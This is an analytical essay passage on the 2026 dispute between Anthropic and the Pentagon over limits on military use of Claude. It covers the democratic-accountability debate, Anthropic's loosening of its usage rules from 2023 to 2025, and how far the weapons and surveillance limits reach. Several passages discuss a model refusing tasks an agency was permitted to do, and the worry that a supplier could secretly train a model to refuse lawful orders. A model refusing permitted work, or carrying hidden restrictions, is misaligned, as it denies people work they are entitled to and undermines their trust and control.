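The government objected mainly to a supplier setting any limits on lawful military use, rather than to the specific limits Anthropic chose. In February 2026 Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic*. He still wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and said the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms". In the post announcing the ban, Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, Breaking Defense reported.

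### Who answers for a war

Emil Michael had made the democratic argument earlier that month. Congress writes the surveillance laws, the president signs them, agencies turn them into regulations and the department complies, he told reporters, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* (2026). A company that adds policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" is taking a decision that belongs to elected officials and the agencies under them. "That is not democratic," he said. He hoped Anthropic would "cross the Rubicon" and accept that existing law was enough. (It was an odd metaphor for civilian control, since Caesar crossed the river to march on his own government.)

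Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut funding. The public has no similar power over Amodei. People who admire his two limits can test their argument on a supplier they like less. If a drone maker with large sales in China forbade the US military to use its aircraft to defend Taiwan, few Americans would care whether the company was sincere.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that former Trump officials founded in 2021, made this argument in what it says was the only friend-of-the-court brief filed for the government in the D.C. Circuit. According to *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026), the institute argues that accountable officials, not chief executives, must make decisions about war. O'Neill, its chief legal affairs officer, added that a company can't market itself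 as indispensable to the country's future and then decide when the country may use the company's technology to defend itself.

Some people with no stake in the government's case agree with part of it. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, asked in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* what standard should decide the permitted uses if not laws passed by an elected Congress. He also argued, in a harsher passage that Gruber (2026) quoted, that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it. But a dictatorship would have the same incentive, so the nuclear comparison doesn't show that the government's demand was democratic.

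The comparison is still awkward for Anthropic. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) points out that the company helped make the case that frontier AI is too dangerous to spread freely. The government then used the same reasoning to argue that the technology should not be in private hands.

The best reply to Michael is that a contract term isn't a law. Anthropic offered a product on certain conditions, and the department could turn it down. The lawyer Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the department normally licenses the rights to use, maintain and upgrade an AI system from its developer, and that the two sides negotiate how far those rights go. Suppliers and customers routinely agree to terms that no statute requires. The demand for any lawful use was also such a term, and it came from Hegseth's January directive, not from Congress.

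Both sides can also point to Google. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a military program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and the company later declined to seek further contracts for it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* reports that Michael hoped Anthropic would come around as Google eventually had. Trope draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a supplier can refuse some military work and still be very useful. Within three years of leaving Maven, Google was helping the Navy find corrosion on its ships and had won part of a large CIA cloud contract.

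But Google stayed out of the work it objected to, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the military and keep its conditions on use. AFPI thought Anthropic had no right to do both.

### The supplier's veto

AFPI's Joel Thayer, who filed the brief, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A supplier that can withhold, alter, or attach conditions to a critical technology may put its users at risk even if it never intends sabotage.

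The department did depend on Anthropic. In February, Claude was the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). "The problem for these guys is they are that good," a defense official told Axios. Michael later described a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how much they relied on the company and that they might lose access (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

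The military had faced a milder form of this problem with ordinary hardware. Trope cites a 2006 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which found that the Army and Air Force lacked rights to technical data they needed to maintain some of their equipment, including the F-22 fighter. A military service may learn only years after a purchase how much the supplier still controls.

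At a hearing in July, the Justice Department lawyer James Harlow described a further difficulty with AI. The military can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specifications, but it can't inspect a frontier model that way, and each update might contain a new, undisclosed restriction. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of the hearing, records Harlow's example from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a model's safeguards had blocked a task that the agency was allowed to do. Judge Lin pointed out that the agency had been using a commercial model. Still, an officer would understandably worry about the same thing happening in combat.

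Michael's favorite example was missile defense. The Golden Dome, a planned shield partly in orbit, might have 90 seconds to destroy a hypersonic missile, he told Pirate Wires. People could not find the missile, tell it from decoys and choose a weapon in that time. Requiring a human decision on each shot could make the system useless.

By Michael's own account, however, Anthropic was open to this use. That weakens the example but does not fully answer the concern behind it, because no contract can list every emergency in which a commander will want an exception. A military planner would reasonably prefer not to need the supplier's agreement each time.

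Amodei replied that the two limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making" (quoted in O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). This is convincing for surveillance, since a ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not restrict a commander in the field. It is less convincing for weapons, because whether to let a system fire without human approval could easily become an operational decision, perhaps an urgent one.

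The word "veto" also overstates Anthropic's control, since the company could neither monitor nor interrupt the department's use of Claude. Anthropic would have to build any technical refusal into the model before delivery. At the July hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued that the government had raised this danger only after learning that Anthropic had no control over deployed models. He added that opacity and privileged access are common to every frontier AI company, and that a real saboteur would agree to anything and then carry out the sabotage.

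A supplier's promise to allow any lawful use gives the department little protection from hidden restrictions, because a supplier could sign it dishonestly or could, in good faith, deliver a model that refuses a legitimate order by mistake. Testing the model and having a second supplier would protect the department better.

Contracts can also address the fear that a company will stop work in wartime. Trope notes that standard federal procurement rules require contractors to keep working while a dispute is pending. Anthropic's prototype agreement may not have included such a clause, but the department could have asked for one without changing the two limits. Before the ban, Amodei had offered to help move the department to another provider without disrupting military operations, according to Common Dreams.

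Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that she too wanted Anthropic to cross the Rubicon, and that the department would have grounds to complain if the company had insisted on its own rules. But she saw nothing wrong with a supplier asking how the military was using a new technology that "fails in unpredictable ways."

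### Whether existing law is enough

Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, according to Fox News (2026). Michael cited a "robust set of laws" on surveillance and said department regulations had governed autonomous weapons for years. On this view, Anthropic's limits were at best redundant, and at worst would put a company's interpretation of words like "surveillance" in conflict with the government's.

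The claim about surveillance is true only if "surveillance" excludes the location records that agencies buy without a warrant. Even Thompson, who thinks the law should be the standard, conceded that the National Security Agency, part of the department, can be "aggressive and creative" in interpreting the law.

The department's agreement with OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with its position. After a public backlash, the two parties added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially purchased data, according to The Hacker News. They would have had little need for this language if existing law had clearly settled the matter. An administration official had described the original deal as resting on "all lawful use", but the department was evidently able to write a restriction on surveillance into a contract.

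For autonomous weapons, Michael was relying on the department's own regulations, which it can revise without a vote in Congress. The choice was therefore between a rule written by the supplier and one written by the customer. Democratic accountability still favors the department, because Hegseth answers to an elected president, but this is a much weaker argument than the claim that Anthropic wanted to overrule Congress.

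Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the absence of a law. Michael held that the military should be free to do whatever Congress has not forbidden. But Congress may never have considered what happens when software can read every purchased record at once. If so, the lack of a ban is a poor guide to what voters or their representatives want, though that doesn't automatically entitle a company to decide for them. The ACLU prefers a new statute, which would satisfy the democratic objection and remove most of the need for the surveillance limit.

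Both law and contracts may fail to address the danger that Futrelle saw in hasty human approval. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that the department's demands are dangerous mainly because flexible rules on AI erode human judgment in ways that are hard to see and harder to reverse.

### Refusing to buy and punishing the seller

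Most of these arguments support the modest conclusion that the department may refuse to buy AI on Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic's defenders largely agree. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, joined a brief on the company's side. Yet in the New York Times interview *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, he called it "perfectly reasonable" for the department to reject such restrictions on principle and treated the punishment of Anthropic as the main issue.

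Judge Lin made the same distinction in August. Her ruling found the department's retaliation unlawful but called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk. Mongan told her that the government might decide not to hire a contractor it disliked, but that this did not make the contractor a supply chain risk.

The modest conclusion does not by itself justify the designation. AFPI further argues that once a company is deeply involved in military operations, the government may treat the company's conditions as a supply chain concern. The D.C. Circuit accepted similar reasoning in September, finding "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

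This argument has some merit. The military mostly used Claude through other companies' products, so canceling Anthropic's own agreement would not have removed it. If the department may refuse to buy Claude from Anthropic, it presumably may also refuse to buy it through Palantir. An exclusion limited to military systems could be no more than a complete refusal to buy Claude.

That reasoning can't justify Hegseth's announcement that defense contractors must end all commercial activity with Anthropic. A contractor's use of Claude to write advertisements doesn't give Anthropic a veto over anything military. Harlow conceded at the hearing that Hegseth had no legal authority to go beyond the procurement actions in the statute. O'Brien and Toropin reported that Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thought even the formal designation looked like "massive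 overreach".

### Sincere and still illegitimate

The accountability argument is just as strong if Amodei was sincere. A sincere executive might even worry the department more than a greedy one, because money won't change his mind. Officials nevertheless often attacked Amodei's motives. Michael called him a liar with a "God-complex" who wanted personal control of the military, according to The Daily Beast.

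On this view, a refusal that hurts Anthropic's business can be good evidence that the company is faithful to its idea of safety. But it doesn't show that the company had any right to set the limit, because that authority belongs to elected officials.

The case against a supplier's limits depends partly on how the supplier enforces them. Anthropic asked for its restrictions openly, in a contract, and offered to help a replacement supplier take over. Secretly training Claude to refuse lawful orders would have been much harder to defend, even for a good cause.

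Whether a supplier's condition is ordinary commerce or close to the veto that AFPI describes also depends on whether the customer has another adequate product to choose. The more Anthropic succeeds in its founding aim of working at the frontier, the harder it becomes to say that a customer who dislikes its terms can go elsewhere.

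## Whether Anthropic loosened its rules to win government work, 2024–2025

By the time Hegseth demanded unrestricted access to Claude, Anthropic was defending two limits, far fewer than it had in 2023. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, prohibited everyone from using Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons", to break into computer systems, or to track people without their consent. Businesses could not use it for facial recognition, predictive policing or "battlefield management applications". Police forces could use it for office work and a few kinds of data analysis, such as finding missing persons, but for little else.

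The policy made no exception for governments. An intelligence agency could have used Claude to summarize its staff handbook, but the policy expressly prohibited gathering information on people to track or report on them, which is much of what such agencies do.

Anthropic was nevertheless already preparing to sell to them. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the lawsuit it filed in San Francisco, dates its work on partnerships and regulatory approvals for government customers to 2023. Some of that work would have been useful even if Anthropic had sold only to civilian agencies, so it doesn't prove that the company had decided to change its rules. But Anthropic evidently wanted government customers before it had rules that suited them.

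### The June 2024 exceptions

In June 2024, Anthropic added a clause to its published policy that lets it write different terms for a government. The clause doesn't name any restriction that Anthropic must keep, and it doesn't limit the exceptions to the United States or to democracies. From then on, an outsider could no longer tell from the published policy what a government customer was allowed to do.

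Anthropic announced the first exceptions, for foreign intelligence analysis, that same month. It gave the appealing examples of fighting human trafficking, uncovering foreign influence and sabotage campaigns, and warning diplomats early of military action so that they might prevent it. But foreign intelligence analysis also includes working out where an enemy commander sleeps.

Anthropic kept its bans on weapons work, malicious cyber operations, disinformation campaigns and censorship. It also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, the level in its scaling policy for models it did not consider capable enough to need stricter protections.

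Anthropic changed its public rules on weapons the same day. The 2023 text had banned using Claude to "utilize" weapons. The 2024 version dropped that word and covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing them. The change is weak evidence of a secret opening to the military, because the announcement still listed the use of weapons among the things that selected agencies could not do. Other public rules became stricter. Anthropic extended its ban on battlefield management from businesses to all users and added a ban on identifying content for a government to censor.

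The exceptions clearly were a loosening, and Anthropic was open about their purpose. It announced them together with the news that two of its models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, were on sale in Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence agencies. It said it was adapting its service agreements to the "unique needs, missions, and legal authorities of governments". That reason is commercial but not necessarily cynical, because a rule against tracking people without their consent makes sense for private individuals but much less for an agency whose legal duty is to watch foreign armies.

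### Inside Palantir's platform

The November 2024 arrangement put Claude on classified networks. Palantir's software accessed models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families through Amazon SageMaker, a service for running machine learning models, and officials could use the models on government data.

Palantir had already sold the same combination to businesses. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in the Anthropic and Palantir announcement that an American insurer had used 78 AI agents to cut part of its underwriting from two weeks to three hours. He promised the government and its allies the same kind of advantage. The companies also said that officials would keep their authority to make decisions.

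Anthropic supplied the department through Palantir, the prime contractor. Companies that ran platforms like Palantir's accepted a special usage policy for defense work, so its limits applied to intelligence officers only indirectly, through those companies. If an officer broke one, Anthropic's obvious complaint would have been against Palantir.

Anthropic would also have had trouble finding out, because it cannot see how the department uses Claude. It could not respond by adjusting the model either. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the department then test themselves before anyone uses it in operations.

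Anthropic could have asked its customers what they were doing. Its terms for federal agencies that buy through a reseller require the agencies to follow the usage policy and to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use. But even if Palantir accepted a similar term, it would need the government's permission to answer honestly about a classified operation.

The companies announced no new exceptions in November, so the written rules stayed as they had been since June, but they became weaker in practice because Anthropic gave up its usual means of enforcement to work on classified networks. Any developer would have had to accept something similar, since a classified network can't send its users' questions to the developer. Still, Anthropic could have stayed off those networks, and it chose to work on them even though it couldn't enforce its rules there.

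### Claude Gov

The department began using Claude Gov in March 2025, three months before the public heard of it. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), Anthropic advertised that the models understood intelligence and defense documents better than ordinary Claude, handled more of the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreted cybersecurity data better. It also said they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

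The last change has an innocent explanation. A public chatbot should be cautious with a document marked secret, because the user has probably stolen it. But an analyst with a security clearance handles such documents all day, and a model that refused to work with them would be useless to that analyst. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Claude Gov can also analyze documents marked top secret, a level above what Palantir's environment had allowed in 2024.

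But the reduction in refusals went beyond work with classified documents. In its complaint, Anthropic describes Claude Gov as less prone to refuse requests it would turn down from civilians, and its examples include "military operations" and threat analysis. This is a more significant change than the one Anthropic had advertised, because any objection to helping plan an operation rests on what the operation does, whether or not the user has a security clearance.

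Anthropic said the Claude Gov models had gone through the same rigorous safety testing as all its others. The announcement gave no results or safety level, although the original exceptions had applied only to level 2. The claim may well be true, but it is limited, since Anthropic says it never tested Claude for fully autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, the two uses it would later fight over. Passing the usual tests is some evidence that Claude Gov was generally as well behaved as other Claude models, but little evidence of how it would behave in a war.

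The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, live safeguards that can sometimes interrupt harmful use, and the usage policy. Claude Gov had a weaker version of each. Anthropic had made it less likely to refuse requests, its monitoring tool could record use but not interrupt it, and a government addendum to the usage policy removed some civilian restrictions.

Fewer refusals can be an improvement. After the commercial model refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic worked with its partners to let the agency use Claude in a way that suited its mission. A disease agency may need to ask questions that a company would rather not answer for the general public. But every customer with a mission can make this argument, and the Department of Defense eventually made it for all lawful uses of Claude.

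### The July 2025 agreement and the one-dollar offer

Anthropic's first direct deal with the Department of Defense (DOD) was an "other transaction agreement", a contract exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. Under it, Anthropic would look for tasks where frontier AI could help, build working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data" (trained further on that data), and advise the department on how adversaries might misuse AI.

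Anthropic's later agreement to adapt models to military data gives some support to a LessWrong commenter's 2024 worry about training models for adversarial work. But work under the agreement made little progress. According to the complaint, the company spent its time identifying where Claude could be useful and was to design a prototype "eventually".

The $200 million ceiling is a poor measure of what Anthropic gained by loosening its rules. The department gave Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI similar agreements with the same ceiling. If one of the four had stricter terms than the others, those terms do not seem to have lowered its ceiling.

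The week before, Anthropic had announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would offer Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and staff. Livermore, in California, is one of the laboratories that design American nuclear warheads. Anthropic expected Claude to support research on energy, materials and "nuclear deterrence", but did not explain how deterrence research fit with its ban on weapons design. Much of the laboratory's work has little to do with warheads, and deterrence research can mean checking that old weapons are safe. Still, someone reading the public policy would probably not have guessed that Anthropic would accept a nuclear weapons laboratory as a customer.

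The government also helped Anthropic with safety research. In 2024, according to the complaint, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to work with the Department of Energy, which owns Livermore and builds the country's nuclear weapons, on evaluating a model in a top secret environment. People without clearances can't easily judge whether a model is giving away nuclear secrets, so even a company that cared only about catastrophic risk would have had reason to want a relationship with the department.

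In August, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for one dollar. The offer, set out in Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government*, included a year of access, technical support, and a version secure enough for sensitive but unclassified work. At that price Anthropic wasn't seeking immediate revenue, but many companies give products away to win customers who will pay full price later, and a year is about long enough for an agency to get used to a tool. The offer is consistent with both public spirit and a standard sales technique, so it hardly helps to decide between them.

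### The refusals to police contractors

In September 2025 the Trump administration was annoyed with Anthropic for being too strict. Officials told the news site Semafor that contractors working with federal law enforcement had asked for an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic had recently declined. Semafor's *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* reported that the rules restricted the use of Claude by the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

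The officials, who spoke anonymously, suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons, and complained that it used vague language to leave itself room for interpretation. But Anthropic had banned nearly all police uses since at least September 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so it did not invent the rule to obstruct Trump.

The complaint about vagueness is fairer. Anthropic had conceded that its wording on law enforcement occasionally made it hard to tell what was permitted. In its *Usage policy update*, it replaced that wording, effective September 15, but maintained that the rules themselves had not changed. Since June 2024, Anthropic had also been free to make an exception for any government customer it chose. Once it had done so for intelligence agencies, a police contractor could reasonably ask why it would not do the same for police, and the answer depended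 on Anthropic's own judgment.

This episode is more informative about Anthropic's motives than most of the others. Anthropic refused customers in private dealings with contractors five months before the public dispute, and the refusals became news because irritated officials talked to a reporter. An interest in reputation or revenue alone doesn't easily explain the refusals, since turning down contractors in private offered little reputational benefit and accepting them would have brought in money.

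This evidence is limited. No figure is public for the business Anthropic turned away, and it may have been small. Anthropic could also have expected its staff to hear of an exception for immigration enforcement and object. The company benefited once the refusals were reported. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* connected them with the company's support for a California AI safety bill, and treated both as part of an effort to look like the good guy.

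### Cyber operations and the end of most restrictions

A month later, Anthropic was preparing to loosen its national security rules again. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), relying on one unnamed source, reported in October that the company planned to let customers such as the Defense Department:

- conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, provided that a human stayed involved;
- get recommendations from Claude about foreign intelligence, where previously it could only analyze the material;
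- generate war games and training materials for the military;
- explore possible future uses in closed test environments.

The first of these is the biggest change in the record. In June 2024, Anthropic said publicly that its ban on malicious cyber operations would survive the government exceptions. Perhaps it never considered a lawful American operation "malicious". But according to Axios, government customers were at that point using Claude only for tasks like analyzing cyber threats, so helping to carry out an attack would have been a new use either way.

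By January 2026, the terms for defense work allowed offensive cyber operations, intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The table compares these terms with the earlier rules.

| Use of Claude | Public policy, September 2023 | Government exceptions, June 2024 | Defense terms, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing foreign intelligence | Mostly prohibited | Allowed for selected agencies | Allowed |
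| Collecting intelligence | Mostly prohibited | Not among the announced exceptions | Partly allowed |
| Offensive cyber operations | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Axios' source said that frontier models had become capable and reliable enough for their use to expand safely. That is a good reason to change a rule based on unreliability, but the source cited no tests, and the change had another possible cause. That same fall, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. Axios also reported that the company had been considering the changes for months, so the demand may not have started the process, though it may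 have sped it up.

Anthropic states in its complaint that its usage policy has "always" prohibited fully autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. That is accurate, but it misleadingly suggests that the policy stayed the same. The 2023 and 2024 policies covered both uses through general bans on weapons work and tracking people, without singling out either use. The court's March 2026 order more carefully describes "broad restrictions that would have prohibited" the two uses. The two limits remained after Anthropic had negotiated away most of the rules around them.

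### What the competitors did

Other AI companies also made room for military work. In January 2024 The Intercept reported that OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, while keeping one on developing weapons. That November, Meta exempted American defense agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use in its Llama license. Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* described both Meta's exemption and Anthropic's Palantir deal as part of a rush for defense customers, driven partly by money. In February 2025 Google withdrew its 2018 promise, made after the protests over Project Maven, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

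OpenAI and Google removed promises that had applied to everyone, whereas Anthropic left most of its public prohibitions in place and exempted particular customers by contract. Anthropic's approach has the advantage that ordinary users still can't use Claude to run battlefield operations, but it is less open. Anyone could see that Google had dropped its promise, while the January 2026 terms for Claude became public largely because Anthropic and the government went to court.

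Anthropic's rules on police surveillance were stricter than OpenAI's in 2025. Gizmodo contrasted Anthropic's broad prohibition with OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring", which allows any monitoring a government has authorized. But Anthropic was ahead of its competitors in classified work. Amodei later boasted that it had been the first to deploy models at the national laboratories and the first to build custom models for national security customers. This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic entered the market reluctantly because of pressure from competitors.

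The comparison also weakens the idea that Anthropic changed its rules because of its special concern for safety. Companies with quite different ideas about AI risk made similar changes within about 13 months. They shared a large potential customer and a government worried about China. Google's leaders also gave a version of Amodei's reason, that democracies should lead in AI.

### Money or doctrine

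Anthropic loosened its rules substantially. Between September 2023 and January 2026, it went from prohibiting most intelligence work to permitting offensive cyber operations. Its defenders can reasonably say that it published the first exceptions and had always reserved the right to update its policy.

The timing of the changes suggests that customer demand drove them. The first exceptions arrived with the first government products, the custom models followed feedback from the agencies, and Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions when the department asked it to. Amodei's public case for arming democracies fits this sequence less well, because he set it out in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, four months after the first exceptions in June. He may, however, have believed it for years.

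Doctrine is a better explanation than money alone for which rules changed. Anthropic made concessions on work against foreign adversaries but refused them on the surveillance of Americans, both to the police contractors in 2025 and to the department later. A company seeking only revenue would have had as much reason to make concessions to the FBI as to the Pentagon. The pattern fits Amodei's argument fairly well, since he wants democracies to be strong abroad but fears what their governments could do at home.

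That argument is a flawed defense of Anthropic's independence because it gives the company few grounds to refuse a military customer anything aimed at foreigners. An executive who wanted the revenue and one who wanted to defend democracy would have made almost all the same concessions. They would probably have disagreed about the police contractors, where Anthropic did what the executive defending democracy would have done. So the critics are right that Anthropic rewrote its rules to suit its government customers, but the record to the end of 2025 doesn't support the stronger charge that it would do so for any customer who could pay.

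## What the two limits forbade and what they allowed

By early 2026, Anthropic had two remaining objections to military use. Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", phrases that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes from the D.C. Circuit's September opinion. During the dispute, Fortune (2026) suggested that the disagreement might depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" in practice.

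### How far each phrase reaches

In his public refusal, Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", where "engaging" means attacking. The contract term refers to warfare, which may be broader than weapons. The term could cover Claude giving orders to a swarm of drones as well as Claude running inside a drone.

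The word "lethal" narrows the limit. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile normally kills nobody, and Anthropic said that every draft of its contract language allowed missile defense, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Emil Michael told Amodei the military does not separate defensive weapons from offensive ones.

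In the other phrase, "mass" distinguishes watching a population from watching one suspect, but it sets no threshold for how many people must be watched. "Surveillance" usually brings to mind wiretaps and cameras, but Anthropic also meant the analysis of records that the government had obtained legally. Coinlive reported that Amodei told his staff that, near the end of the talks, the department wanted to delete a clause about "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". A ban on collection alone would have achieved little, because agencies were already buying the data. "Americans" leaves out foreigners abroad and, depending on the definition, perhaps non-citizens living in the United States.

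### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

The department's policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and which it updated in January 2023. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, sorts weapons under the directive by the role of the human operator:

- A semiautonomous weapon, with a human "in the loop", attacks only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected.
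- A human-supervised weapon, with a human "on the loop", selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it.
- An autonomous weapon, with the human "out of the loop", needs no further intervention once someone has activated it.

The directive sets out an approval process for autonomous weapons rather than banning them. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not require a person to decide on each attack. A commander can satisfy the rule by studying the area, judging that the weapon suits it and switching the weapon on, after which the weapon may select every target itself.

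Anthropic's limit was therefore stricter than the directive. The department could field a fully autonomous weapon after the required review, but it could not use Claude in one. Michael was right that department regulations already governed such weapons, but those regulations set out how officials get permission for them.

Supervised weapons are harder to classify. Amodei's February wording may allow them, because an operator who can stop an attack isn't out of the loop "entirely". In June, he described Anthropic's principle as "a human makes the final decision", which seems to exclude them unless failing to press a stop button counts as a decision. If the weapon fires within seconds, the operator might not have time to press it.

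Congress requires the department to tell the defense committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. But as of April 2026 Congress had passed no law on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. The limit had little immediate effect. The Congressional Research Service noted that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon.

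### What the law allows with Americans' data

Agencies can buy Americans' data without a warrant, and Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) points to the lack of federal limits on what they may then do with it.

The gap mattered less when people had to read the records. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post on the dispute, gives the example of an agency looking for a dissident in a huge database of messages. Ordinary software can search for the dissident's name, so the dissident avoids writing it. A language model can search for meaning instead, and could give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The post calls this a lawful use of AI. That may be too confident, since punishing people for low scores would face serious constitutional challenges. But officials could compile the scores long before anyone had a punishment to challenge.

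According to The Next Web, Amodei had privately objected to "all lawful uses", arguing that American law permits domestic surveillance. The limit on Claude was meant to prohibit by contract some of the surveillance that the law allows.

Anthropic could withhold Claude, but it could not stop an agency from buying records or analyzing them with other tools. JBizNews' *How the FBI can conduct mass surveillance* argues, based on remarks by FBI director Kash Patel, that the authorities can already watch citizens at scale without help from AI companies.

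Foreign intelligence makes the limit harder to apply. Just Security explains how two relevant legal authorities differ. Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act starts with a particular foreign target, such as one person's email address. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order, also allows agencies to collect in bulk without a target. Under one program, the National Security Agency recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas, presumably including some by American tourists, and kept the recordings for 30 days.

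Anthropic supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence, so an analyst could apparently ask it to summarize a foreign target's calls with Americans. Whether that would be mass surveillance of Americans depends on whether the limit covers everyone whose words Claude reads or only the people the analyst wants to learn about. The second reading is more natural, because the first would make much foreign intelligence work impossible. But under the second reading, the answer depends on the analyst's purpose, which nobody outside the agency can easily check.

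### Four cases

The table applies the limits to four plausible tasks and compares the results with American law and the department's rules.

| Task for Claude | Anthropic's limits | Law and department rules | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing foreign intercepts | Allowed | Allowed under Section 702 or Executive Order 12333, with conditions | Searching the intercepts for information on large numbers of Americans |
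| Ranking targets for human approval | Allowed | Allowed; a person still selects the target | Letting the system attack without that approval |
| Profiling Americans from purchased data | Forbidden on a mass scale | Largely allowed; no warrant needed to buy the data | Profiling one suspect, which is not "mass" surveillance |
| Guiding a drone that attacks after losing contact | Allowed if a person chose the target beforehand; otherwise forbidden | Semiautonomous in the first case; autonomous, and subject to special approval, in the second | How precisely the person described the target |

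Drones are the most difficult case. Enemy jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so armies want drones that can finish an attack alone. If the operator has already picked out a particular tank, a person chose the target, even though the drone completes the attack. But if the tank has left and the drone attacks a truck instead, the drone has selected the new target itself.

But the directive also lets a person select a group of targets. An operator might approve an attack on "the armored vehicles on this road" and leave the drone to choose among them. The operator could describe the group more and more loosely until the approval barely limited the drone's choice, and neither the directive's definition nor Anthropic's wording specifies when the weapon would become fully autonomous.

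A language model is also unlikely to steer the drone. Claude would more plausibly plan the mission or write some of the software. The ban on autonomous "warfare" might cover the planning, but it is less clear that it would cover the programming.

### Two kinds of reason

In public, Amodei defended the weapons limit mainly on the grounds that models were unreliable, but called mass surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and a threat to fundamental liberties. In private, he separated the technical and moral arguments less clearly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he told the department by email that Claude was unsafe for both uses, given its training and testing. One of his worries about surveillance was technical, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". He said the proposed restrictions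 came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing how the military conducts operations. This was tactful, because the department resented moral instruction. Anthropic says it never tested Claude for either use, so his judgment that it was unsafe was an inference from its general behavior.

If Claude never made a mistake and always did exactly what its user intended, the argument from unreliability would disappear, but the argument from rights would become stronger because Claude would be much better at spying on people.

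The weapons limit follows directly from Anthropic's founding worry about unreliable systems. Mass surveillance is a different danger, in which the system works well and the people in charge of it do harm. Many people would include this in AI safety, and Amodei's later writing treats it as central, but it isn't the problem Anthropic was founded to solve. The weapons limit therefore fits the founding purpose better, but it is also more likely to be temporary.

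Better models alone would not be enough to end the weapons limit, because Amodei also said that such weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, "which don't exist today".

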